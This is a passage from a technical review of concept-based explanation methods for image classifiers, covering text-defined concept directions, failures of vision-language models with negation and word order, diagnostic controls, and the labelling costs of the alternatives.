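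TEXTER then generates an image that excites the top six neurons and returns the three phrases from a list that are closest to the image's mapped features. For transformers, it first rewrites the activations with a sparse autoencoder, because single neurons gave poor images. With the autoencoder, a vision transformer assigned 99% of the generated images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph, up from 11% without it. For a ResNet-50, the share fell from 92% to 83% when the autoencoder was added.

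The choice of neurons is evidence about what the classifier uses, but the choice of words only reflects what is detected in the generated picture, since it depends on which phrase matches that picture best. High agreement on the class doesn't show that the words describe what the classifier uses, because a generated picture of a typical cat would pass that test even if the classifier had recognised the cat in the photograph by its cushion.

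TEXTER also scored highest in the main numerical comparison. For a ResNet-50, its phrases had an average CLIP-based similarity of 0.227 to the generated images, compared with 0.207 for Moayeri and colleagues' method and 0.205 for random phrases from the list. But TEXTER chose its phrases by their similarity to those same images, which gave it an advantage over the other methods.

In one example, a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect. For "stick insect", TEXTER returned phrases such as "slender antennae" and "slender body segments", and Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. For "water snake", it returned "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look". Some of these phrases reflect what people know about snakes more than what a photograph shows. They can appear because TEXTER draws from a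 list of descriptions that a language model and an image-captioning model wrote for the two classes. Such a list makes sensible explanations likely, but it may leave out a shortcut unrelated to either class. The twig explanation is still plausible, and covering the fragments and rerunning the classifier would test it.

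## How text-defined directions go wrong, and how to notice

A text-defined direction can be wrong because of the text encoder, the joint model's knowledge of the concept, the map to the target model, or the search through a long list of phrases. In each case the result is still a vector with a derivative for every class, so the output looks normal.

### Negation

Joint models respond to the things a phrase mentions and mostly ignore words such as "no" and "not". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues measured this in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) with NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, the model picks the right description of an image from four, so guessing would score 25%. On VOC2007, a set of everyday photographs, CLIP scored 82% when the right description named something present and 3% when it only said that something was absent.

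A score so far below chance shows the model is making a consistent mistake. Many of the wrong options deny something that is in the picture. For a photograph of a dog, the right answer might be "This image does not include a cat" and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" matches the word "dog" to the dog and picks that wrong answer. Alhamoud and colleagues also embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each object. The two groups overlapped in CLIP's space, but an encoder trained only on text kept them apart.

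Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, a more recent joint model. Tests from 2026 gave similar results. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested the original CLIP on COCO, another set of everyday scenes. It scored 69.1% on affirmative answers, 39.3% on answers that affirm one thing and deny another, and 6.8% on answers that only deny. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports average scores of 35.3% for LongCLIP and 28.4% for SmartCLIP, two variants that accept longer captions. In *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched with SigLIP 2 for "a car is present but no traffic light", and all five top images contained a traffic light.

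One likely cause is that captions rarely mention what is missing. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. Negation does have some effect on CLIP's text encoding, though. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) located parts of the text encoder that process it. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a direction in CLIP's space associated with negation, and used it to make CLIP more sensitive to negation without retraining. But adding one fixed vector to every negated phrase would not give correct CAVs. It would move "no stripes" and "no wheels" by the same amount, and the part of "no stripes" that represents stripes would still point the wrong way.

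If the encoder ignores "no", the CAV for "no stripes" is close to the CAV for "stripes", and its derivative has the wrong sign. This error hardly affects lists of single words but is serious for sentences from radiology reports, which often record that a condition is absent. A sentence such as "no pleural effusion" near the top of the ranking for pleural effusion would be a sign of it. A medical joint model does not solve the problem. BiomedCLIP, which Nicolson and colleagues used for their X-ray classifier, did 15.8% worse in NegBench when choosing between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity" than when choosing between two conditions.

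To check how a joint model handles negation, the analyst can embed "stripes" and "no stripes", subtract the same mean text embedding from both, and take the cosine similarity of the results. A value near 1 means that the negation has almost no effect on the direction.

### Writing an exclusion without "not"

To test the absence of a concept, the analyst can reverse the sign of its CAV, $v$, since the derivative along $-v$ is minus the derivative along $v$. Contrasting two concepts takes slightly more care. Suppose the text vectors for "tiger cat" and "tabby cat" have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The table compares three vectors that could represent "tiger cat, not tabby cat", each scaled to length one.

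| Vector | Cosine with "tiger cat" | Cosine with "tabby cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two, as if the encoder ignored "not" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Tiger cat" minus its component along "tabby cat" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Tiger cat" minus "tabby cat" | 0.32 | −0.32 |

The sum raises the scores of both cats equally. Removing the "tabby cat" component gives the vector zero similarity to "tabby cat". Only the difference lowers an image's score for having tabby features.

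Kim, Choi and colleagues compared ignoring an unwanted object in image search with penalizing images that contain it. They built a benchmark in which every image collection includes pictures with the unwanted object. With CLIP, the plain query had a mean average precision, a measure of how high the right images rank, of 63.2. This rose to 73.2 when they removed the unwanted concept's direction from the text vector, and to 82.8 when they also measured the unwanted object in each image and subtracted a penalty.

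They conclude that a single text vector can at best ignore a concept. Their proof assumes that the amount of a concept in an image is never negative, and it covers the part of CLIP's training that pulls matching pairs together. It explains why such training doesn't produce a vector with a negative coefficient on the unwanted concept. An analyst can still make one by subtraction, as in the last row of the table.

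Image searches can handle negation more simply by scoring each concept separately. Moayeri and colleagues looked for orange cats that were not indoors by requiring high scores for "cat" and "orange" and a low score for "indoors", with thresholds set in standard deviations from the mean. Pokhrel and colleagues also replace each denial with a question about presence. Their method raised one CLIP model's accuracy on COCO from 24.8% to 82.4%, partly by comparing the four answers with one another, so the model evidently had much of the visual information it needed. The method suits missing objects better than denied actions, since finding a skier does not establish whether the skier is looking at the camera.

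### What LG-CAV's "not" prompts show

The problem with negation bears directly on a published use of text-defined directions. Huang and colleagues used LG-CAVs to improve existing classifiers. For each class $k$ of ImageNet, they found the class $k'$ that the classifier most often confused it with, and fitted an LG-CAV to "a photo of class k, not k'". They then retrained only the classifier's final layer, giving more weight to images that scored high along this direction. With $n_k$ as the number of training images in class $k$, the weight of image $x$ is

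$$\omega(x) = n_k \, \frac{e^{\cos(v, f(x))}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\cos(v, f(x'))}} ,$$

where the sum runs over the images of that class. The weights differ only mildly. An image with a cosine of 0.75 gets about 22% more weight than one with 0.55.

Accuracy rose on all nine networks, by 0.68 points for a DenseNet-169 and by 0.22 to 0.51 points for the others. The gains are small but repeatable, because the standard deviation over four runs was at most 0.04 points on the networks for which Huang and colleagues report it.

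If CLIP had encoded "not" correctly, the method would have favoured tiger cats that look least like tabbies. If CLIP ignored the word, the text vector was closer to the sum in the table above, and the method favoured tiger cats that share features with tabbies. Extra training on these borderline cases can also improve a classifier, so the gain doesn't show whether the direction represents difference from tabbies or similarity to them.

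Part of the gain may not depend on the directions. The final layer received 20 more epochs of training, and Huang and colleagues don't report the accuracy after the same training with equal weights. Their nearest comparison is knowledge distillation, which trains the same layer to imitate CLIP's predictions and uses no CAVs. Distillation gained 0.39 points on the DenseNet-169, more than half of LG-CAV's 0.68. LG-CAV beat distillation on every network by 0.13 to 0.33 points, so the weighting may well have contributed.

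A second experiment shows that gains of this size don't require negation. For 40 ImageNet classes, Huang and colleagues used affirmative descriptions from Wikipedia, such as "a cat animal with orange, gold, and red stripes", which raised accuracy by 0.39 to 0.91 points. Comparing these gains directly with those on the full dataset is unreliable because this experiment used fewer classes.

Repeating the ImageNet experiment with four other sets of weights would settle most of this: equal weights, weights from "a photo of class k", weights from "a photo of class k and k'", and weights from the difference between the two text vectors. If the "and" prompt did as well as the "not" prompt, the word "not" would have contributed nothing. The current result supports the reweighting procedure as a small improvement, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an LG-CAV can represent an exclusion.

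### Word order and attributes

Joint models also have trouble telling which words go together. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave four models a picture and two captions that differed only in word order. One test swapped attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another test swapped the two sides of a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

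The fault depends on the joint model. BLIP, a model from the same period, got 88% of the attribute pairs right, but it assigned a probability of 81% to "the grass is eating the horse".

Ordinary benchmarks had not revealed the weakness because they mostly test whether a model can find the picture that goes with a caption. Most of the models did this almost as well after the researchers shuffled the words in the captions. If only one picture in the collection contains both a horse and grass, a model can match it to "the horse is eating the grass" without using the word order, and training rewards the same shortcut.

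An analyst who embeds "a red car beside a blue bus" may therefore get a CAV for red, blue, cars and buses in any arrangement. As with negation, the analyst can check for this by swapping the colours, embedding the new phrase and comparing the two centred vectors. If they are nearly the same, the analyst can't use the phrase to draw a conclusion about red cars in particular. Adding separate vectors for "red" and "car" does not help, since a picture of a blue car and a red bus contains both. The analyst needs edited pictures in which only the car's colour changes.

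Training on harder examples improved the results for attributes and order, but not for negation. NegCLIP, which came out of this work, answered 28.6% of NegBench's COCO questions correctly, compared with 39.2% for the original CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of captions with negations raised its score to only 54.4%.

### Concepts the joint model or the target model barely knows

Single words can fail too. Moayeri and colleagues tested models trained on ImageNet on recognising handwritten digits and house numbers through mapped activations, and most did only slightly better than chance. They suggest that the models haven't learned what distinguishes digits, since this would help little with ImageNet. But the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors also did poorly on handwritten digits, so the result doesn't show which part failed.

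Two further measurements would separate the possibilities. The analyst first classifies the digits with the joint model's image embeddings. Poor accuracy means the text vectors are unsuitable, regardless of what the target model encodes. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on the target model's activations with labelled digits. If this classifier fails, the target model doesn't encode the digits in a form that any CAV could capture. If both measurements give good accuracy but the mapped activations still fail, the problem is the map.

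Colours were the least reliable attributes on RIVAL10, yet when Moayeri and colleagues tested plain squares of colour, most target models named the colour more accurately than CLIP did. The test had only one square for each of 11 colours, so a single mistake lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. The two results are compatible because a square contains only one colour, whereas a photograph contains many, and the score for "blue" doesn't indicate which object is blue. In one of their examples, a classifier built on the concept scores mistook a truck for a ship, and the concept that most favoured the ship was "blue", which came from the sky.

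Specialist terms carry a similar risk, because captions from the internet seldom contain them. For a phrase like "blue whitish veil", a feature of some skin lesions, the joint model may capture only the ordinary meanings of the separate words. The top-scoring images would then be ones that a dermatologist would call blue or pale without seeing a veil. A quick first check is to compare the full term's ranking of the images with the rankings from its individual words. If "blue" alone gives nearly the same order, the specialist term has added little.

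Captions may also pass on social associations. If the people in pictures captioned "nurse" are mostly women, the vector for "nurse" can contain a component for women, and a classifier that responds to gender will appear to respond to nursing. The analyst can check for this by scoring pictures of men and women in the same uniform and setting. A consistent gap between the two groups shows that gender affects the score. The analyst can then subtract the component along "woman", as with "bald" and "male", and see how much the derivative changes.

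### A concept that exists only in the map

The map can make a target model appear to encode a concept that it doesn't. Suppose the joint model has separate coordinates for "stethoscope" (A) and "white coat" (B), both with mean 0 and variance 1. On the probe images, which include many doctors, the two have a correlation of 0.8. The target model has a single activation, equal to B, so its only information about stethoscopes is what white coats imply.

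A least-squares map from the target model to the joint space predicts B perfectly. It predicts A as

$$\hat{A} = 0.8\,B ,$$

because people in white coats often have stethoscopes. The score for "stethoscope" then has a correlation of 0.8 with the joint model's own score, which looks like successful detection. The map's overall R² is also high. It explains 64% of the variance of A and all the variance of B, which averages to 0.82, higher than the 0.72 that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues measured for their ImageNet classifier.

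The other way of using a map gives the correct answer here. A regression that predicts the activation from both coordinates gives A a coefficient of 0 and B a coefficient of 1, because stethoscopes don't improve the prediction once the white coat is known. Mapping the text vector for "stethoscope", (1, 0), into the target model therefore gives 0.

But a text vector rarely contains only one concept. If the vector for "stethoscope" also contains "white coat" at half strength, it is (1, 0.5), and the map turns it into 0.5. The table also includes the pattern of the joint model's score, which is Cov(*a*, *s*)/Var(*s*) and doesn't require a map.

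| Method | Pure text vector (1, 0) | Mixed text vector (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the activations (filter) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Mapping the text | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pattern of the score | 0.8 | 0.63 |

Rescaling the CAV to length one makes the problem worse. If a class output equals three times the activation, the mapped mixed vector gives a derivative of 1.5. Rescaling turns 0.5 into 1 and the derivative into 3, the same as for "white coat". Even a trace of "white coat" in the text vector would produce a full-strength CAV. Analysts should therefore record the length of each mapped text vector before rescaling it. If it is much shorter than the mapped vectors of well-known concepts, and the original text vectors had equal length, the target model may have little that matches the phrase.

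Another check needs no labels. The analyst collects held-out images with nearly the same joint-model score for "white coat" and tests whether, among them, the mapped score for "stethoscope" still follows the joint model's "stethoscope" score. In the example it can't, because the activation is the same for all of these images. The analyst has to guess the accompanying concept, but the top-scoring images usually suggest one.

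### Probe images from another domain

The coefficient of 0.8 reflects a correlation in the probe images, not a property of the target model. Suppose that correlation is 0 in photographs of restaurant kitchens, where white coats are common and stethoscopes are not. The map still predicts stethoscopes for chefs in white coats, so its "stethoscope" score is unrelated to whether a stethoscope is present. Testing on held-out images from the original collection would not reveal this error.

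Measuring R² on unlabelled images from the new domain reveals the problem. With the same means and variances as before, R² falls from 0.64 to −0.64 for A and from 0.82 to 0.18 overall. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

If the probe images include enough chefs, and enough doctors in ordinary clothes, to bring the correlation to 0, the map's coefficient for A becomes 0 and the invented concept disappears. A varied collection is therefore safer than a large one in which the same things always occur together. General photographs can't supply this variety for X-rays, because they don't show tubes and leads varying independently of disease. Xing and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they mapped emotion vectors between two models and found that neutral faces worked better as probe images than ImageNet pictures did.

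### Chance hits in a long list

The top phrase in a long list can look far more convincing than it is, because the largest of many values is likely to be high by chance. Suppose none of 5,000 phrases has any connection to a class, and their derivatives vary independently around zero with a normal distribution. The largest will typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, which a single phrase chosen in advance would reach by chance only about once in 9,000 attempts. With 20,000 phrases, the typical maximum is about 4.0 standard deviations.

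People add to the effect by looking for phrases that suggest an explanation. If an analyst would find 2% of the phrases on a list plausible as shortcuts, a random selection of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one of them. Some of the noise in the chest X-ray rankings probably arose this way.

The simplest protection is to use the ranking only to choose hypotheses, then check them by editing images, a test that doesn't rely on the same text vector.

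### Controls

The checks so far each target one suspected fault. The following controls cover several at once.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | Chance hits; an offset shared by all phrases | A wrong concept that really affects the class | Yamauchi and colleagues compared their phrases with random ones |
| Map fitted to shuffled image pairs | Chance hits; an offset; errors in the program | Invented concepts; negation errors | Proposal |
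| Untrained target model | Detection that needs nothing the model has learned | Errors in the text vector | Proposal |
| Concept known to be absent | Invented concepts | Faults specific to other concepts | Proposal |
| Second joint model | Gaps in one joint model's knowledge | Faults that both joint models share | Huang and colleagues compared several joint models |
| Labelled images | A direction that detects the wrong thing | Sensitivity errors, if used only to test detection | Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10's attribute labels |
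| Masked or edited images | Concepts the classifier doesn't use | Side effects of the edit | Tokas and colleagues hid image regions; the skin study added ink dots |

The three proposals follow from how the methods work, so the entries beside them are predictions, not measured results.

For the shuffled map, the analyst keeps both sets of stored features but pairs each image's activations with the joint embedding of a different image. The fitted matrix should then be close to zero. If the CAVs still include the constant term, every phrase will get nearly the same derivative, which reveals the offset. After removing the constant and scaling the CAVs to length one, the analyst can rank the whole list again and note the largest derivative. Repeating this with 99 shuffles shows how large the top derivative gets without any real link between the text and the activations. Near-synonyms still map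 to similar vectors, so this comparison accounts for repetition in the list, unlike the calculation that treats phrases as independent. If the largest derivative from the real map exceeds those from all 99 shuffles, this shows only that the map carries some information, and the top phrase may still be wrong.

As a control, the analyst fits a new map to an untrained target model, which has the same architecture but random weights. Random layers still preserve a good deal of information about colour and brightness. If "red" is as easy to detect in the untrained model as in the trained classifier, detecting it in the trained classifier is weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

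The analyst can also test a concept that is certainly absent from the target model's input by converting each probe image to greyscale for that model and giving the joint model the colour version. A map fitted to these pairs may still score well above chance for "red", because strawberries and fire engines are usually red and the target model recognises their shapes. That score measures how well the map can predict "red" from features that usually occur with it. If the score with colour images is hardly any better, the original CAV for "red" probably relies on the same features.

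A second joint model is easy to add, but its agreement with the first is limited evidence that a CAV is right, because both models can have the same weakness. CLIP, SigLIP and AIMV2 all do badly on negation, for example, so they could agree on a wrong CAV. A larger joint model isn't always better, either. For LG-CAVs in a ResNet-18, Huang and colleagues got a concept accuracy of 77.45% with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 78.22% with the smaller ViT-B/32, which also did better in their three other target models. They attribute this to the smaller model's larger image patches, which may favour whole objects over local detail.

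A small labelled set can be most informative if the analyst chooses it to break the suspected association. In the stethoscope example, 40 randomly chosen pictures of doctors and other people would mostly seem to support the invented concept. Ten pictures of each combination, with and without a stethoscope and with and without a white coat, would reveal the error, because the false score would separate the coats perfectly but the stethoscopes no better than chance. The analyst could then test whether the classifier's predictions depend on the stethoscope by painting it out of the ten pictures that show one with a white coat and running the classifier again.

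## What text saves, and when to use images instead

An analyst can easily collect forty labelled pictures for one suspected concept, but not for each of the 5,000 phrases on a long list. With text, the analyst fits one map, perhaps on a fifth of ImageNet's training images, and then needs only one pass through the text encoder for each concept. Whether this saves effort depends mostly on how many concepts the analyst wants to test.

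### A break-even calculation

The comparison below counts only people's time and rests on assumed figures, which readers can replace with their own.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60 labelled positive images per concept, because the accuracy of its CAVs stayed high above that number in three networks. Finding and checking one image takes 15 seconds, so 60 take 15 minutes. Using random photographs as negatives adds no time.

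To define concepts from text, one person spends eight hours choosing a joint model, fitting the map and testing it. The analyst then spends one minute per concept looking at the images that score highest for it.

| Concepts | Labelled images | Text, checking every concept | Text, checking only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 hours | 8.1 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 100 | 25 hours | 9.7 hours | 8.8 hours |
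| 5,000 | 1,250 hours | 91 hours | 8.8 hours |

The two methods take the same number of minutes when $15n = 480 + n$, which gives $n \approx 34$ concepts. Labelling images is much faster for five concepts, but for 5,000 it would take one person more than seven months of full-time work.

The number of concepts needed before text saves time overall depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten positive images per concept are enough, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, labelling takes 2.5 minutes per concept and text saves time only after 320 concepts. If a radiologist needs a minute for each image, text saves time from the ninth concept. If suitable labels already exist, text saves no labelling.

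Records made for other purposes sometimes contain usable labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues obtained CAVs for a chest X-ray classifier by running a program that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, then using its output to sort the X-rays. A hospital with such reports can get example-based CAVs for the findings the program covers without anyone labelling the X-rays by hand.

Existing labels can be wrong, though. Tokas and colleagues found unreliable labels for 27 of the 170 concepts in a version of Broden made up of image crops, including "clock", "mouth" and "faucet". They noticed because text vectors separated the positive and negative images for these concepts poorly. They first suspected the vectors, but saw from the images that the labels were at fault.

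The choice also depends on the number of classifiers. Labelled images of stripes can be reused with any classifier, but a map works for only one layer of one target model, and the analyst has to refit it after retraining that model. Someone who wants to follow the same five concepts through 20 versions of a classifier is probably better off labelling images once.

### Faster computation doesn't reduce labelling

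FastCAV is a quicker way to compute an example-based CAV. It takes the average activations of the concept images and subtracts the average over all the images, including the random ones. With $n$ concept images, $N$ random images, and averages $\bar{a}_c$ and $\bar{a}_r$, the result is

$$\bar{a}_c - \frac{n\,\bar{a}_c + N\,\bar{a}_r}{n + N} = \frac{N}{n + N}\,(\bar{a}_c - \bar{a}_r) .$$

This points in the same direction as the difference of means, so FastCAV produces a pattern direction.

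FastCAV computed concept activation vectors (CAVs) 46.4 times faster on average than training a linear classifier. For a ViT-B/16, with an average of about 140,000 activations per layer, FastCAV took 1.1 seconds per CAV and the linear classifier took 50.5. The two methods' CAVs separated concept images from random ones about equally well, with accuracies of 0.82 for FastCAV and 0.81 for the linear classifier.

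The saving matters most for repeated fits. Refitting one CAV 500 times, as Kim and colleagues typically did, would take about seven hours at the slower speed and nine minutes at the faster one. Doing this for 100 concepts would take 15 hours at the faster speed instead of 29 days. But labeling the 6,000 positive images for those concepts would still take 25 hours under the assumptions above.

FastCAV's directions also varied less between refits than the linear classifier's. For the ViT-B/16, the average cosine similarity between refits was 0.79 with FastCAV and 0.41 with the linear classifier. However, Schmalwasser and colleagues changed only the random images and kept the concept images fixed, so these figures don't measure how much a CAV would change with another 60 pictures of the concept.

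Machine time is rarely the obstacle to defining directions from text. If a graphics card can process 500 images a second, passing 256,000 images through two models takes about 17 minutes. Some methods need far fewer images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, for example, fits its directions to a few hundred.

### Costs that remain with text

The calculation applies only if a suitable joint model exists. One exists for everyday photographs, and Nicolson and colleagues could use BiomedCLIP for chest X-rays. But a factory that inspects welds may not find one that can distinguish porosity from undercut, two kinds of defect. Training one would require many captioned weld images, so labelling 60 pictures per defect would almost certainly be cheaper.

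Probe images from the right domain need no labels, but in medicine even unlabelled images can require permission to use.

Reading the results also takes time, and more classes take longer. To compute their relevance scores for the X-ray classifiers, Nicolson and colleagues judged 50 sentences for each of five classes in two models, 500 in all. At half a minute each, that would take just over four hours. Reading 50 phrases for every ImageNet class would mean 50,000 judgements per model.

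### Letting a model label the images

An analyst can also turn text into labels without using a joint model's scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes asking a model that takes images and text a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it contains stripes. The analyst uses the probability the model gives to "yes" as the label, and can then fit an ordinary CAV.

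A question can express details that a single text vector tends to blur, such as which of two vehicles is red, though the answers would still need checking. Asking questions also takes much more computation for long lists of concepts. Scoring 1,000 images for 5,000 concepts takes five million questions, while a joint model needs only 1,000 image embeddings and 5,000 text embeddings.

### Generated images as the examples

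A CAV fitted to generated images needs neither a joint model nor a map.

*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* compares CAVs from generated images with CAVs from real photographs. The researchers chose 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and collected 50 to 120 real images of each. Three generators, Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GPT-Image-1, each made 200 images per concept from fixed prompts. The researchers computed CAVs in the last two convolutional layers of four ImageNet classifiers.

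The average cosine similarity between the generated and real CAVs was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Similarity varied widely across concepts and models. For "cloister", Stable Diffusion reached 0.89 and GPT-Image-1 only 0.39. For "cast iron", none of the three models got above 0.31.

Generated images of the same concept were also more alike than real ones, with an average similarity in CLIP's space of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.74. CAVs from different batches of generated images therefore agreed closely, which could give an analyst false confidence. If every generated picture of cast iron shows a black frying pan, the CAV will be stable but may represent frying pans rather than cast iron.

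To see whether using generated images changed the explanations, the researchers used Visual-TCAV, a method that scores how much a concept contributes to a class. For "cast iron" and the class "waffle iron", the score was 0.130 with real images and 0.027 to 0.041 with generated ones. For "honeycombed" and "honeycomb", it was 0.193 with real images and 0.110 to 0.193 with generated ones. The average absolute difference over all concepts was only about 0.04, but many scores were below 0.1.

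In the last test, GPT-Image-1 edited each concept out of the class images. The score fell by 0.031 on average with real CAVs and by 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. Scores from generated CAVs often started lower, which may explain part of this gap. The edits seem to have removed something the classifiers used, because larger drops in the real CAVs' scores went with larger drops in the class's probability (rank correlation 0.66).

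These results are a good reason not to treat generated images as equivalent to photographs, at least when the prompts are simple. They don't show that generated images are worse than text-defined directions, which the evaluation doesn't include. A cosine of 0.54 is hard to judge on its own, because CAVs from real photographs also vary.

Generating images saves labelling but uses more machine time than a map. Each set of 200 images took five to ten minutes on a graphics card with 10 GB of memory. At that rate, 5,000 concepts would take 17 to 35 days on one card. OpenAI charged about $150 for the GPT-Image-1 images, including the edited ones.

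### Hiding the concept and measuring the output

Hide and Seek, the method of Tokas and colleagues, starts from text but doesn't use a direction in the target model at all. It works as follows:

1. A joint model, SigLIP, retrieves the 50 images that best match the concept's text vector.
2. SigLIP compares each patch of an image with the same vector. The method selects patches that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 7% of them.
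3. The method hides these patches in up to seven ways, such as blurring them or filling them with black. It keeps the version in which the change to the image's embedding points most nearly along the concept's vector.
4. The target model classifies the original image $x_i$ and the masked image $\tilde{x}_i$.

With $M$ as the probability of the class, $K$ as the number of images and $s$ as the standard deviation of the differences, the concept's score is

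$$\frac{1}{s} \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i) \big) .$$

Dividing by $s$ lowers the scores of concepts with erratic effects, but it also means the score doesn't measure the size of an effect. A concept that lowers the probability by 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 2, while one that lowers it by 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20 scores 1.

Because the method needs only outputs, it works on models whose activations are unavailable. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten captioning models, including GPT-4o, and measured whether hiding an object led to fewer male or female words in the captions. A necktie shifted the captions towards male words in nine of the ten models. The method does need word probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

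For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned three classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and on COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes. To get reference scores, they blacked out each concept in 100 images and averaged the drop in the class's probability. The masks came from existing annotations for CelebA and from automatic detection and segmentation for COCO-Stuff.

The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference scores, across 52 concept-class pairs for CelebA and 2,060 for COCO-Stuff. The post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs) learn to imitate the classifier's predictions from concept scores, and their final weights are the scores compared with the reference. The table shows the best of three versions in each column.

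| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ViT | CelebA, ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff, ViT | COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Best PCBM | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.168 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |

Hide and Seek did best in every column, although its correlations on COCO-Stuff were low. Errors in the automatic masks may partly explain this. The detector's boxes overlapped with human-drawn ones by 0.67 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. TCAV was also at a disadvantage on COCO-Stuff because its concept images were Broden crops, not scenes like those the classifiers were trained on.

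This comparison may favour methods that hide the concept, because the reference scores also come from hiding it. To address this, Tokas and colleagues ran a test that doesn't use masks as its reference. They added a coloured block to some of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained 11 classifiers as the share of images with blocks went from 0% to 100%. As that share rises, the classifier can rely more on the block and less on real concepts, so the average score of the real concepts should fall.

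They correlated this average with how well each classifier performed without the blocks. For Hide and Seek, the correlation was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. For TCAV, it was 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. The correlations for the three PCBMs ranged from −0.84 to 0.71 on CelebA and were all negative on COCO-Stuff.

This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection. The test shows that Hide and Seek's scores fall when a classifier stops using real concepts, but it doesn't show that the method ranks those concepts correctly, and Tokas and colleagues tell users to rely on the ranking. The test also suits methods that measure how much the output changes. A TCAV score depends only on the signs of derivatives, so it needn't fall when the derivatives become smaller.

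None of these comparisons includes a text-defined direction, so it remains unknown whether *TextCAVs* or LG-CAV would have done better than TCAV here.

The choice of images matters for this method too. When Tokas and colleagues retrieved faces from two other collections, the CelebA correlation for the ResNet-18 fell from 0.615 to 0.571 with the first and 0.463 with the second. Images in the second collection are cropped tightly around the face, so they often leave out necklaces, hats and hairlines.

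On an A100 graphics card, a full run took 238 seconds, and explaining a second classifier with the same images and concepts would take another 6 seconds. TCAV took about 350 seconds for each classifier, not counting the time to label its images.

Hide and Seek can't test concepts that have no location, such as lighting. Masks can also hide more than intended. For example, a mask over a smile covers any lipstick too, so hiding either one could have caused the output to fall.

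### Screening with text and confirming with images

Describing concepts in text takes so little effort that an analyst can cover a long list, then use a few well-chosen images to test the concepts that look suspicious. If the classifier's activations are available, the analyst can rank the whole list as Nicolson and colleagues do, look at the top-scoring images for the first 50 concepts, and keep about five suspects. The analyst then needs labelled images only for these five. For each, 20 images with the concept and 20 similar ones without it are used to check the direction and for editing.

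Under the earlier assumptions, setting up the map takes eight hours, looking at the images for 50 concepts takes 50 minutes, and collecting 200 images takes another 50 minutes. The total is about 9.7 hours before any editing, compared with 1,250 hours to label images for all 5,000 concepts. Finding closely matched images will probably take longer than 15 seconds each, but even at two minutes each, the total is below 16 hours.

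The 40 images for a concept can also improve its CAV, as labelled images do in the full version of LG-CAV. Images used this way can't serve as an independent test, so the analyst should set some aside for testing.

The procedure's weakness is that the analyst collects no images for concepts that rank low. If the text-defined direction for "hospital marker" is wrong, the marker may rank low even though the classifier depends on it, and the analyst may never test for that dependence. The analyst should therefore collect labelled images for any concept that would do serious harm if the classifier used it, whatever its rank.

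The table applies these considerations to common situations. The figure of 30 concepts comes from the break-even calculation and changes with its assumptions.

| Situation | Where to start | What to do before relying on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 30 common concepts; activations available | Labelled images and a difference of means | Refit with different positive images |
| Many common concepts; exploration only | Text-defined directions | Run the controls for chance hits and look at the top-scoring images |
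| Many specialist concepts; a joint model for the field exists | Text-defined directions with probe images from the field | Have an expert check whether the top-scoring images show what each term means |
| Specialist concepts; no suitable joint model | Images labelled by an expert | Test on images from another source |
| Reliable labels already exist | Example-based CAVs | Inspect a sample of the labels |
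| Many concepts; a finding that must be defended | Text for screening, then labelled images for the suspects | Edit the images and report how many concepts the screening covered |
| Few concepts; a finding that must be defended | Labelled images, including matched pairs | Edit the images and measure the change in the output |
| Only outputs available; the concept occupies part of the image | Hide and Seek | Inspect the masks and repeat some of them by hand |
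| Only outputs available; the concept has no location, such as lighting | Pairs of images that differ only in the concept | Check that the edits changed nothing else |
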